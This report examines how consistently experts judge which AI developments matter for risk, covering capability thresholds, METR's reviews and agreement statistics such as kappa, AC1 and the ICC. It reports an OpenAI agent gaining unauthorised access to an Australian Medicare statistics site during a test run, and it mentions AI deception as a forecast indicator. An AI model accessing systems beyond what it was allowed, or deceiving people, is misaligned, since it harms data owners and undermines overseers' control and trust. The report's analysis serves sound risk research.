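# How far experts agree on which AI developments matter for risk

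## What it means to call an AI development significant for risk

A *significance judgment* is a judgment about whether an AI development should change an assessment of risk. The development might be a model passing a test that its predecessor failed, a laboratory publishing a new training method, or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own, using software tools) doing something that nobody asked it to do. Much of this news has little bearing on whether AI will one day cause serious harm, but some of it matters a great deal, and people who work on AI risk have to decide which developments matter, often within days and on partial information. The risks in question are mostly large ones: biological weapons made with AI help, major cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control.

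Governments and companies act on judgments about which AI developments are significant for risk, so it matters whether the people who make those judgments agree. If two qualified people regularly reach opposite verdicts on the same result, each verdict depends more on who made it than on the result.

### Who makes the judgment and what follows from it

Developers make the judgments with the most immediate consequences. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that sets capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before the company treats it as more dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known weapon, and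 CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and kept the biological safeguards of the previous public model. Access also depends on such safeguards. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone may use Fable, which has strong protections in biology and cybersecurity, but organisations must apply for access to Mythos, the same model with looser protections.

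Government institutes usually advise decision-makers rather than make decisions themselves. The Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe* describes a new AI Safety Institute that will monitor and test emerging capabilities and share its findings with ministers and regulators, who keep their existing responsibilities. When such an institute judges a development significant, the effect depends on who acts on its advice.

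Sentinel, a team of forecasters that tries to anticipate large-scale catastrophes, goes through millions of news items a week. Language models sort the items first, and the human forecasters then assign probabilities to some of those that remain, so software makes most of the decisions that an item is "routine" before any forecaster sees it. According to Sentinel's summary, one of its weekly briefs gave an 8% chance (range 5% to 18%) that Meta would have the most capable general-purpose AI system at the end of 2025. The same brief put the team's overall status at green, meaning that it saw no signs of a catastrophe in the short term. The range shows some of the uncertainty in the forecast, but the colour is a single verdict for the whole team and hides any differences between its members.

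Finally, policy staff decide whether an event calls for rules and, if it does, write them. They often rely on the judgments of everyone described above, and they answer to people who want to know who was hurt in the event and who is to blame.

### Harm, thresholds and beliefs

Calling an AI development "significant" can mean at least three things: that it did a lot of harm, that it crossed a threshold somebody had set, or that it should substantially change what people believe about later risk. A development can be significant in one of these senses but not another, as two cases from the autumn of 2026 show.

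The first began in June, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* that the agent was on a test run that involved research into public spending on medicines. OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and file names, and that there was no indication that it had accessed patients' personal details. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that some of the files were not public. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September.

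On the facts OpenAI gave, the harm was small. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, calling the consequences "minor in terms of direct implications" and the incident "completely unacceptable". He added that there might be more serious implications in other areas. That is a claim about later risk, since an agent that can enter a statistics site uninvited may enter a more sensitive system. By calling the incident unacceptable, he also assigned blame for the intrusion, and perhaps for the months of silence after it, but blame is not an assessment of risk. A researcher coding the press conference for significance would have to decide whether to code the direct harm, the later risk or the blame.

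It is harder to say whether the breach crossed a threshold. Several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution, but when a reporter asked if OpenAI had escaped criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly. The government instead began to write new thresholds. It accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one for a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. It also planned a regulator with power to penalise companies that do not notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. This response was large for an event with minor direct effects and makes sense only as a reaction to what the event implied, but it does not prove that the government interpreted the event correctly.

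In the second case, nobody had been harmed. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and judged that it had not crossed CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The evidence included an exercise in which teams used the model on two technical scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders marked the teams' reports, and none scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the graders estimated that the submissions would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5, and 27 of the 32 participants thought they could not have completed their task in the 16 hours available without Mythos 5.2.

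One measure was rising while another was still low. Mowshowitz accepted the verdict because the improvement was modest, but asked what higher number would have changed it. Unless the company states that number, a second assessor with the same data can reproduce the verdict only by sharing the first assessor's sense of where the threshold lies. Mowshowitz describes the marginal threshold decisions as "a function of vibes", and also doubted that the method would catch a step change before it came. If that is right, "below the threshold" fairly describes this model but offers little reassurance about the next one.

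The same commentator, reading the same document, rejected Anthropic's decision on another threshold, which concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. Ajeya Cotra summarises its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Overall capabilities must be advancing, or the company must expect them to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation of that research by AI must be a plausible cause. In an outside review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true, since a warning threshold is useful only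 if it is set well short of the danger. But in a survey that offers only the labels "significant" and "routine", a person who reports "threshold crossed" will appear to disagree with a person who reports "risk low".

Anthropic wrote in a financial filing in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, concluded that the company had already met it. The judgments differ partly because they concern different dates, as METR's review looked back to July. They also differ because the measurement is uncertain. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval that Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is two times, which falls within that interval, so careful people can disagree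 about whether Anthropic has met it. Access to the evidence was also unequal, and Cotra did not see the material that Anthropic redacted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that this included most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had "multiple plausible interpretations" even for those who saw it.

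Thresholds also change. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to two of them, for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. An unchanged model may fall below an old threshold but above the new one, so verdicts are comparable over time only if they use the same wording of the threshold.

The harm a development causes can differ from how much it changes beliefs about risk, most clearly in Cotra's ranking of the news. Cotra calls the METR assessment, which harmed no one, the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, much bigger than an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Incidents can change beliefs too. Anthropic raised its own assessment of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

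For example, suppose a forecaster gives a later catastrophe a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19. An event then occurs that the forecaster thinks is three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The odds become 3 to 19, and the probability rises to about 14%. If the event had been equally likely either way, the probability would have stayed at 5%, however much damage the event did. Two forecasters can agree on every fact about an incident and still disagree about its significance, because they disagree about how these two likelihoods compare. They may also have expected different things beforehand. Mowshowitz remarked that the finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed "seems like what has been obviously happening", though the same article reports that METR's work moved many people towards shorter timelines. News that confirms what a person already believed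 changes that person's forecast little, however important the subject. Some studies measure an event's significance in advance by its value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to a nearer question to change their forecast of a later outcome.

### Reliability, validity and the people who judge

*Reliability* is how far another rater, or the same rater at another time, would reproduce a judgment. Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which different people give the same item the same label or score. Agreement within one rater is the match between the labels that one person gives to the same item on two occasions. A rater can be steady and still disagree with everyone else. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* describes a case close to this, in which three experts scored AI responses on five-point scales. The 2026 study found one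 of them, Rater C, internally consistent and consistently severe. Where Rater A gave a response 4 for its handling of boundaries, Rater C gave the same response 2 in 163 cases out of 170. The two were evidently applying different standards, and the study warns that an average of their scores may match no expert's view. (Strictly, a test of agreement within Rater C would have needed a second round of scoring.)

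*Validity* is how far a judgment is correct, and raters who all agree can still be wrong. How hard it is to check depends on what "significant" is taken to mean. Investigators can establish what an agent took from a website, and assessors can test a model against a clearly defined threshold, but a claim about later risk can't be checked until later. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025) describes the same problem in watching for new epidemics, where a weak signal may be the start of a trend, a brief blip or noise, and observers know for certain only once the trend has or has not appeared. Nobody wants to wait for a possible AI catastrophe to find out whether a judgment was correct, so most research on significance judgments can measure whether raters agree but not whether they are right.

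Studies also define *expert* differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 people in 37 countries, required either two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Policy advisers can qualify under that rule, but a gifted engineer who has never worked on risk may not. The definition can affect a study's results. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI specialists knew little about the central ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least were also the least worried about catastrophe. The survey cannot show whether learning these ideas makes people worry or whether worried people are more likely to learn them. Either way, a panel of machine learning researchers and a panel of safety researchers are likely to start from different estimates of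 the risk.

A *superforecaster* is a generalist with a record of accurate forecasts. Unlike a job title, that record is evidence of forecasting skill. But it comes mostly from questions that resolve within months or a few years, and the skill may not carry over to forecasting an unprecedented catastrophe.

### The study that nobody seems to have done

To measure how far experts agree, a study could give several experts the same list of, say, a hundred new AI results and have each expert label every result significant or routine without seeing the others' answers. No published study appears to have done this. The public verdicts on Mythos 5.2 and on METR's assessment can't substitute for such a study, because the people who gave them had read one another's views and had not all seen the same evidence.

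The nearest analogues come from studies of how scientists judge scientific work. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists rated the significance of 743 individual comments from reviews of papers in the Nature family of journals. They gave the same rating on a three-level scale 59.9% of the time, and agreed 85.8% of the time on the yes-or-no question of whether a comment was correct. This gap does not show that significance is harder to judge, because three options leave more room for disagreement than two, and Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, is about the same for significance and correctness (0.31 and 0.28). The ratings also had nothing to do with risk. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) reanalysed expert scores for the novelty of 98 research ideas, on a scale from 1 to 10, and concluded that such scores vary widely even among specialists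 in the field. Novelty is part of what makes a result noteworthy, but it indicates little about whether the result is dangerous.

Other substitutes are closer in subject but differ more in form. Delphi studies, in which anonymous experts answer a survey over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing one another's, have rated broad categories of AI risk. Forecasting panels and surveys have collected probabilities for long-run outcomes. Conditional forecasts and structured debates bear directly on belief change, but they mostly concern events that had not yet happened when the forecasters answered. Elicitations, which are controlled procedures for drawing probabilities or ratings from experts, have linked benchmark scores to estimates of cyber risk. AI incident coding has the right form, since several people label the same list of real events using a rubric, a written scale that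 describes what each label requires. However, the coders mainly record the kind of incident and the harm it did.

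## How agreement between raters is measured

Researchers measure agreement with several statistics, and the same ratings can score high on one and low on another. The gap is widest when one label is rare, as "significant" probably is among AI results. A figure such as "90% agreement" therefore means little unless you know how often the raters used each label.

### Agreement and chance

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters gave the same label. It is easy to understand, but Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give two reasons not to compare it across studies. First, raters agree by accident more often when they have fewer labels. Two people choosing at random between two equally likely labels agree half the time, and with three labels they agree a third of the time. Second, accidental agreement rises when one label is very common.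 If two raters choose at random between two labels but each uses the common one 95% of the time, they will agree on 90.5% of the items.

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is how often two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

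Suppose two experts label the same 100 AI results as significant or routine, and each marks 10 as significant. They have five of these in common. The experts then agree on 5 significant results and 85 routine ones, or 90% of the total. By chance, both would say "significant" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and "routine" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

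Now suppose that each expert marks 50 results as significant and that 45 are on both lists. They still disagree about 10 results and agree on the other 90%, but chance agreement is only 50%, so kappa is 0.80.

In the pair that marked 10 results each, each expert passed over half of what the other had flagged, compared with a tenth in the pair that marked 50 each. Artstein and Poesio show that for a rare label, kappa is roughly the share of one rater's rare labels that the other rater also gave. For the first pair, that share is 5 out of 10, close to the 0.44 from the formula. Most of that pair's 90% agreement comes from results that neither expert flagged.

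### The dispute over rare labels

Many researchers consider this fall in kappa a defect and call it the prevalence paradox. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms, two annotators checked samples from each stage of an analysis. Kappa fell to 0.000 in subsets where one annotator gave every item the same label, despite high raw agreement, and the study describes kappa as "heavily deflated". In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters reached 97% agreement on one item, but kappa was only 0.027.

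The critics object mainly to how kappa defines chance. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), the statistician Kilem Gwet argues that the calculation treats every rating as if the raters had assigned it at random, which Gwet considers unacceptable. McHugh, who writes about clinical and laboratory research, also doubts the assumption that raters guess on every item. This assumption is false when, for example, an expert reads 85 unremarkable papers and calls them routine.

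Kappa's defenders reply that reliability is hard to show when nearly all the items are alike. Artstein and Poesio call the low values surprising but justified. Reliable raters must be able to tell the categories apart, and when one category dominates, raters who give every item that label also reach high agreement. The annotator in the AI-harms study who never varied may have been right every time, but those labels don't show that the annotator would have noticed an exception.

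Gwet's alternative, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. With two labels, chance agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of items that the raters mark as significant. It never exceeds 50%, and it shrinks as the label becomes rarer. For the experts who marked 10 results each, it is 18%, and AC1 is 0.88. Holley and Guilford's G fixes chance agreement at 50% and gives 0.80 to both pairs of experts. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compared such statistics on a million two-by-two tables and favoured G, with AC1 close behind when G was the benchmark. But with two labels, G is twice the percent agreement minus one, so it adds no information to percent agreement.

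If each expert again marks 10 results as significant, but no result is on both lists, they still agree on 80% of the results, because they both call the same 80 routine. Kappa is −0.11, G is 0.60 and AC1 is 0.76. A reader who saw only the AC1 would think that the experts agreed quite well, even though they never agreed that a result was significant.

*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. It also reports Vach and Gerke's objection that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and does not repair the original measure. AC1 alone would be a poor choice for significance judgments, where people act on the rare label.

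de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ*, propose a simpler way out. They would publish the full table of joint ratings and report agreement separately for each label. Positive agreement is twice the number of items that both raters flagged, divided by the total number of flags. It answers a practical question: if one expert flags a result, how likely is the other to flag it too? For the experts who marked 10 results each and shared 5, the answer is 50%. The matching figure for "routine" is 94%.

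### Experts with different thresholds

Two experts can also understand the field in the same way and still get a low kappa. Suppose they rank the 100 results in the same order of importance, but one marks only the top 5 as significant and the other marks the top 30. They agree on the top 5 and the bottom 70, which is 75% of the results. Chance agreement is 68% (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.70), so kappa is 0.22.

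| Two experts labelling 100 results | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each marks 10, 5 in common | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 | 50% |
| Each marks 50, 45 in common | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% |
| Each marks 10, none in common | 80% | −0.11 | 0.76 | 0% |
| Same ranking, one marks 5 and the other 30 | 75% | 0.22 | 0.65 | 29% |

These experts disagree only about how important a result must be to count as significant, but anyone who saw only the 0.22 would probably conclude that they disagreed about which results were important. Given how many results each expert marked, 0.22 is the highest kappa possible. Cohen proposed dividing kappa by its maximum, which would give these experts a perfect 1. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* notes that later researchers forgot this correction, and finds that the correction seems to make kappa a worse estimator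 overall. Researchers could avoid the problem by asking experts to rank or score the results before labelling them.

Whether a difference in thresholds should count against the raters depends on what the study is for. Artstein and Poesio point out that kappa forgives some of it, because it uses each rater's own label frequencies to calculate chance. Scott's pi, an older statistic, pools the frequencies of both raters, and for the experts who marked 5 and 30 results it is only 0.13. Artstein and Poesio prefer the pooled version for testing whether other people could reproduce the labels, since a new rater might have either threshold. (The "Fleiss' kappa" that many studies report for three or more raters is really an extension of pi, so two papers that both report "kappa" may have calculated chance differently.)

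Pi and kappa usually differ only slightly. Artstein and Poesio illustrate the reasoning behind kappa with an investor who has one optimistic and one pessimistic analyst. The two will often disagree, but when both say "buy", the investor has better reason to trust the advice than if two optimists had said it. Similarly, a result that both a habitual sceptic and a habitual worrier call significant deserves more attention than one that two worriers flag.

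Differences in threshold also appear in real data. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, analysed how two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted the records of 149 Winnipeg patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same class for only 43% of the patients. The Winnipeg neurologist called 84 cases certain, against 44 for the New Orleans neurologist, and was more confident of the disease in 70 of the 85 disagreements. Landis and Koch therefore tested whether the neurologists used the scale differently overall, separately from their agreement on individual patients.

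### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation between judgments of the same thing, and divide it into three kinds. *Level noise* is variation in how harsh or lenient raters are on average. *Pattern noise* arises when raters put the items in different orders, for example because one expert worries more about cyberattacks and another about biological weapons. *Occasion noise* is variation in one rater's judgments of the same item at different times.

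The experts who marked 5 and 30 results differ only in level, and the neurologists differ mostly in level. Rater C's severity in the study of mental health responses is also a difference in level. Occasion noise can be large too. McHugh cites research on bone density X-rays in which reliability coefficients for repeated readings by the same person ranged from 0.15 to 0.90.

A single kappa mixes all three kinds, although they call for different remedies. If experts differ in level, the study's organisers can define the threshold more precisely, or collect scores and adjust for each person's average. If two experts rank the results differently, a shared threshold would not help, and they would have to discuss what makes a result dangerous. To detect occasion noise, researchers must show raters some items again after enough time has passed for them to forget their answers. Without these repeats,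 researchers can't distinguish the effect of a rater's passing mood from a settled difference of opinion.

### Ordered scores and probabilities

Basic kappa counts every disagreement equally. That is reasonable for unordered labels, such as whether an incident involved fraud or a cyberattack, but for ordered scores it ignores how far apart the ratings are. Two experts who rate a result 4 and 5 out of 5 agree more closely than two who rate it 1 and 5.

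Weighted kappa deals with this by giving each disagreement a weight that grows with its size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

The researcher chooses the weights, and the choice can change kappa a great deal. For the Winnipeg patients, the table in Landis and Koch gives an unweighted kappa of 0.21. If a disagreement's weight rises in proportion to the number of steps between the two diagnoses, kappa is 0.38, and if it rises with the square of that number, kappa is 0.52. Weighting raises kappa here because 64 of the 85 disagreements were only one step apart. Readers therefore need to know which weights a study used to interpret its weighted kappa.

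Krippendorff's alpha follows the same idea but works for more kinds of study. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can be calculated for any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing (Krippendorff, 2011, *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*). That makes it useful for expert panels, whose members often skip questions outside their field. The researcher also chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings, based on the type of data. In one of Krippendorff's worked examples, four observers rate 12 items on a scale from 1 to 5, with 7 of the 48 ratings missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the numbers are treated as labels, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as quantities with equal steps between them.

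For probabilities and other numerical ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. In its basic form it is:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + error variance)

The ICC is high when the items differ from one another much more than the raters differ about each item. This makes it a relative measure, as de Vet and colleagues illustrate with weighing scales. An error of half a kilogram hardly matters for adults, who range from about 50 to more than 100 kilograms, but makes the scales useless for newborn babies. Likewise, a panel's forecasts of ten unlikely catastrophes, all at 1% to 3%, may have a low ICC even if its members never differ by more than a percentage point or two. Adding a few near-certain events to the list will raise the ICC, even though the members agree no more closely about the catastrophes.

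The ICC has several versions. The consistency version disregards constant differences in level between raters, while the absolute-agreement version counts them as error. Suppose one forecaster's probability is always 10 percentage points above another's, and each forecaster's probabilities vary across events with a standard deviation of 10 points. The consistency ICC is then 1, and the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.67. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both, because a gap between them is a sign of systematic bias and so a direct way to detect level noise. Researchers should also report whether their ICC describes one rater or the average of several, since an average is usually more reliable.

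The standard ICC treats the difference between 1% and 6% like the difference between 50% and 55%, though in the first case one forecaster thinks the event is six times as likely as the other does. To give more weight to differences near zero, researchers can convert the probabilities to log odds before calculating the ICC, or use alpha with Krippendorff's bipolar distance, which gives more weight to differences near both ends of the scale. With that distance, the gap between 1% and 6% counts about seven times as much as the gap between 50% and 55%.

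Cohen's kappa suits two raters with unordered labels, and Krippendorff's alpha suits larger panels or incomplete data. Weighted kappa or the ordinal form of alpha suits ordered scores, and an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) or a numerical form of alpha suits probabilities.

### How high is high enough?

Landis and Koch described agreement as "slight" for kappa values up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. They called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing their example of agreement between neurologists. Many later users have adopted the labels without this warning.

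Other writers require higher values. McHugh considers any kappa below 0.60 inadequate. Artstein and Poesio describe a convention from content analysis under which 0.80 is good and values from 0.67 to 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. They also quote Krippendorff's later view that even 0.80 is "a pretty low standard". The kappa of 0.31 for scientists rating the significance of review comments would therefore be "fair" to Landis and Koch but too low by these other standards.

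Kappa is not the proportion of correct labels, so McHugh overstates the case for strictness by suggesting that a reliability of 0.50 to 0.60 means some 40% to 50% of the data are wrong. The experts who marked 10 results each had a kappa of 0.44 but disagreed about only 10 results in 100. Agreement also cannot establish that a label is correct.

Treating one of the bands as a target can also distort a study. Biege, Brockhoff and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, developed a classification of the factors that affect how organisations respond to cyber incidents, and decided to stop revising it once kappa reached 0.61, the bottom of the "substantial" band. Early rounds gave 0.39 and 0.527. The team then merged categories it kept confusing, including three about managing people and their work, and kappa rose to 0.721. This was sensible if the distinctions did not matter. But researchers could raise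 agreement about AI results in the same way, by merging "worth watching" with "routine", and lose the distinction that policy staff wanted.

The choice of statistic can also change how the level of agreement is labelled. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so their agreement was "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. A guide for radiologists, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, advises against applying the Landis and Koch bands to AC1.

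Sampling error in kappa is often wider than the bands. The formula that McHugh gives puts the 95% confidence interval around the kappa of 0.44 at about 0.12 to 0.77, or from "slight" to "substantial". Only 15 of the 100 results received a "significant" label from either expert, and nearly all the information about that rare label comes from those 15. To measure agreement about rare but important results, a study would need a much longer list, or one that deliberately included more results likely to be labelled "significant".

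*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* sensibly points out that what counts as good agreement depends on what people will do with the assessment. A kappa of 0.44 may be enough to choose which papers deserve a second reading, but that level would be worrying if one person's label decided whether a company tightened its safeguards.

### Why Delphi consensus is a different measure

Delphi studies usually report consensus instead of kappa or alpha, and the 272-person survey of AI risks had its own consensus rule. Under a typical rule, an item might reach consensus when at least 80% of the panel choose the same answer. Such a rule applies to one item at a time and does not correct for agreement by chance.

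If ten panellists labelled AI results at random without reading them, each saying "routine" 90% of the time, at least eight would say "routine" for about 93% of the results. Those results would meet an 80% threshold for consensus, but kappa and alpha would be close to zero because the panel could not tell one result from another. A panel can also miss the threshold by splitting seven to three on many items, yet still distinguish the more important results from the less important ones far better than chance.

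Delphi panels also break the reliability tests' condition that raters work independently, because the experts see one another's answers by design. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff requires this independence, and data from raters who have discussed their judgments cannot show whether other people would reach the same judgments. If the experts move closer together in the second round, they may have learned from good arguments or merely given way to the majority, and the consensus figure is the same in both cases. The first round is a better measure of independent agreement because no one has yet seen the group's answers.

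## Conditional forecasts of which events would change risk estimates

The most direct evidence on how people judge the significance of AI developments comes from *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute. The researchers asked two groups how much each of 13 possible developments would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The raters were imagining these events, which is easier in some ways and harder in others than judging a result that has just appeared. The data are also getting old, as they were gathered between May 2022 and May 2024. But both groups rated the same events and answered in numbers, so their answers can be compared.

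### From 24 interviews to 13 questions

The team first interviewed 24 people for about an hour each, 21 of them experts and three of them superforecasters. It found the experts through its funders and its own contacts, and they were a worried group. Thirteen of the 21 put the chance of AI-caused extinction above 10%, while the median expert in the institute's earlier forecasting tournament had said 3%. (Extinction here means a world population below 5,000, with AI as a proximate cause.)

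Interviewers asked each expert to name an event that was at least 10% likely by a given year, often 2030, and would raise their risk estimate the most. They then asked the same question about later dates. The experts' answers often shared broad themes. Fifteen of the 21 named a sign related to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and ten named concrete harms.

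Most of these ideas were too vague to settle later, so staff rewrote them as *indicator questions*, which ask about nearer events and have rules for deciding the answer. The raters judged these questions rather than the original ideas. One interviewee feared a warning shot in which AI locked many people "out of control of their own destiny". The resulting question, on "administrative disempowerment", resolves yes if AI systems do any of five things in some country by 2030, such as stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election or cutting at least 1% of the population off from their money for a year. The question writers chose many of these thresholds themselves, and adjusted them if an event would otherwise have been nearly certain to happen or not to happen.

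This process produced 75 questions. At 20 minutes a question, one person would have needed 25 hours to rate them all, so eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each one. The experts had less time, so five of the institute's staff and collaborators who knew their views well rated the questions for them. The team used the two sets of rankings to pick 13 questions for a longer survey. Eleven came from the interviews, including two that the team chose at random from the lower half of the rankings to check the filter. The other two were popular questions on the forecasting site Metaculus.

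The same eight superforecasters took the longer survey in July 2023. They were sceptics, with an average estimate of 0.25% for extinction by 2100. They had already taken part in a long debate project with worried experts. Eleven concerned experts, whose average estimate was 16.8%, also took the survey. Each expert saw three or six randomly chosen questions, so every question has only four to six expert ratings. The team later gave the superforecasters, but not the experts, ten more questions, two from the interviews and eight from forecasting sites.

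McCaslin and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether interviews produce better questions than forecasting sites do. This did not require a representative sample of experts, and the evidence on agreement is a by-product. Among questions about 2030, the superforecasters rated the interview questions nine times as informative on average as the popular ones from forecasting sites (p = 0.025), though most of the interview questions had already passed a filter that used the same forecasters.

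### How the study measured value of information

Each rater in the survey gave three probabilities. P(U) is the rater's current estimate for the "ultimate question", extinction by 2100. P(c) is the probability that the indicator event happens, and P(U|c) is the estimate of extinction the rater would give if it did. These determine a fourth, P(U|not c), the estimate if the event does not happen, because the two conditional estimates, weighted by how likely each case is, must average to P(U). People found this hard, and many at first gave answers implying that extinction and the event together were more likely than extinction alone. The survey prompted them to revise.

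To measure the size of a change in belief, the study uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For a move from an old probability q to a new probability p, it is:

KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

KL is zero if the two probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. The value of information, or VOI, is the average of the two possible changes, weighted by how likely each is:

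VOI = P(c) · KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) · KL(P(U|not c) ‖ P(U))

No indicator question can be worth more than the answer to the ultimate question itself. That maximum is the entropy of U, which measures how uncertain the rater is to begin with:

H(U) = −P(U) log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) log(1 − P(U))

McCaslin and colleagues divide VOI by H(U), the rater's initial uncertainty, and report the result as a percentage of the maximum. Without this step, every event would get a tiny score from a rater who starts at 0.1%, because that rater has little uncertainty to reduce.

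One superforecaster's answers on administrative disempowerment illustrate the formula. This forecaster put extinction at 0.1% and the event at 0.5%. The extinction estimate would rise to 10% if the event happened and fall to about 0.05% if it did not. With logarithms to base 2, KL is about 0.529 bits for the rise and 0.0002 bits for the fall. Weighting these by 0.5% and 99.5% and adding them gives about 0.0029 bits. The entropy of the forecaster's original extinction estimate is about 0.0114 bits, so the question scores 25% of the maximum.

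| Rater | Extinction now | Chance of event | Extinction if it happens | Extinction if it does not | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The superforecaster above | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.05% | 25% |
| Thinks the event would double the risk | 0.1% | 18% | 0.2% | 0.08% | 1.2% |
| Agrees with the superforecaster, but thinks the event ten times less likely | 0.1% | 0.05% | 10% | 0.095% | 2.3% |

On average, the other seven superforecasters gave the event an 18% chance and would hardly have changed their estimates if it had happened. Even a rater who thought an 18% event would double the risk would score it at only 1.2%.

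Two people can also agree on how much an event would change the risk and still give it very different scores. If a second forecaster also expected a hundredfold rise in risk but put the chance of the event at 0.05%, the score would be 2.3% instead of 25%. A low correlation between two people's VOI scores may therefore come from different views about what is likely to happen. Only the change in the risk estimate matters when judging a result that has already appeared, because its probability is no longer in question. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) note in *CruxBench* that the main measures of how informative a question is can rank the same questions differently.

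### How far the two groups agreed

Both groups rated the same 13 questions. Scores are mean percentages of the maximum VOI, and the multiplier is the average factor by which raters would multiply their estimate of extinction risk if the event happened. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system with roughly the full range of human abilities.

| Event | Superforecasters' rank | Score | Multiplier | Experts' rank | Score | Multiplier |
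|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **By 2030** | | | | | | |
| Administrative disempowerment | 1 | 3.55% | 13.4 | 1 | 1.26% | 1.9 |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 2 | 1.68% | 2.5 | 4 | 0.64% | 1.2 |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible | 3 | 1.37% | 1.9 | 6 | 0.18% | 0.8 |
| A top lab's AI deceives people, at high cost | 4 | 0.98% | 3.2 | 3 | 0.85% | 1.1 |
| An AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet | 5 | 0.27% | 1.1 | 7 | 0.15% | 0.8 |
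| AI arms race with no dominant side | 6 | 0.26% | 1.0 | 5 | 0.37% | 1.1 |
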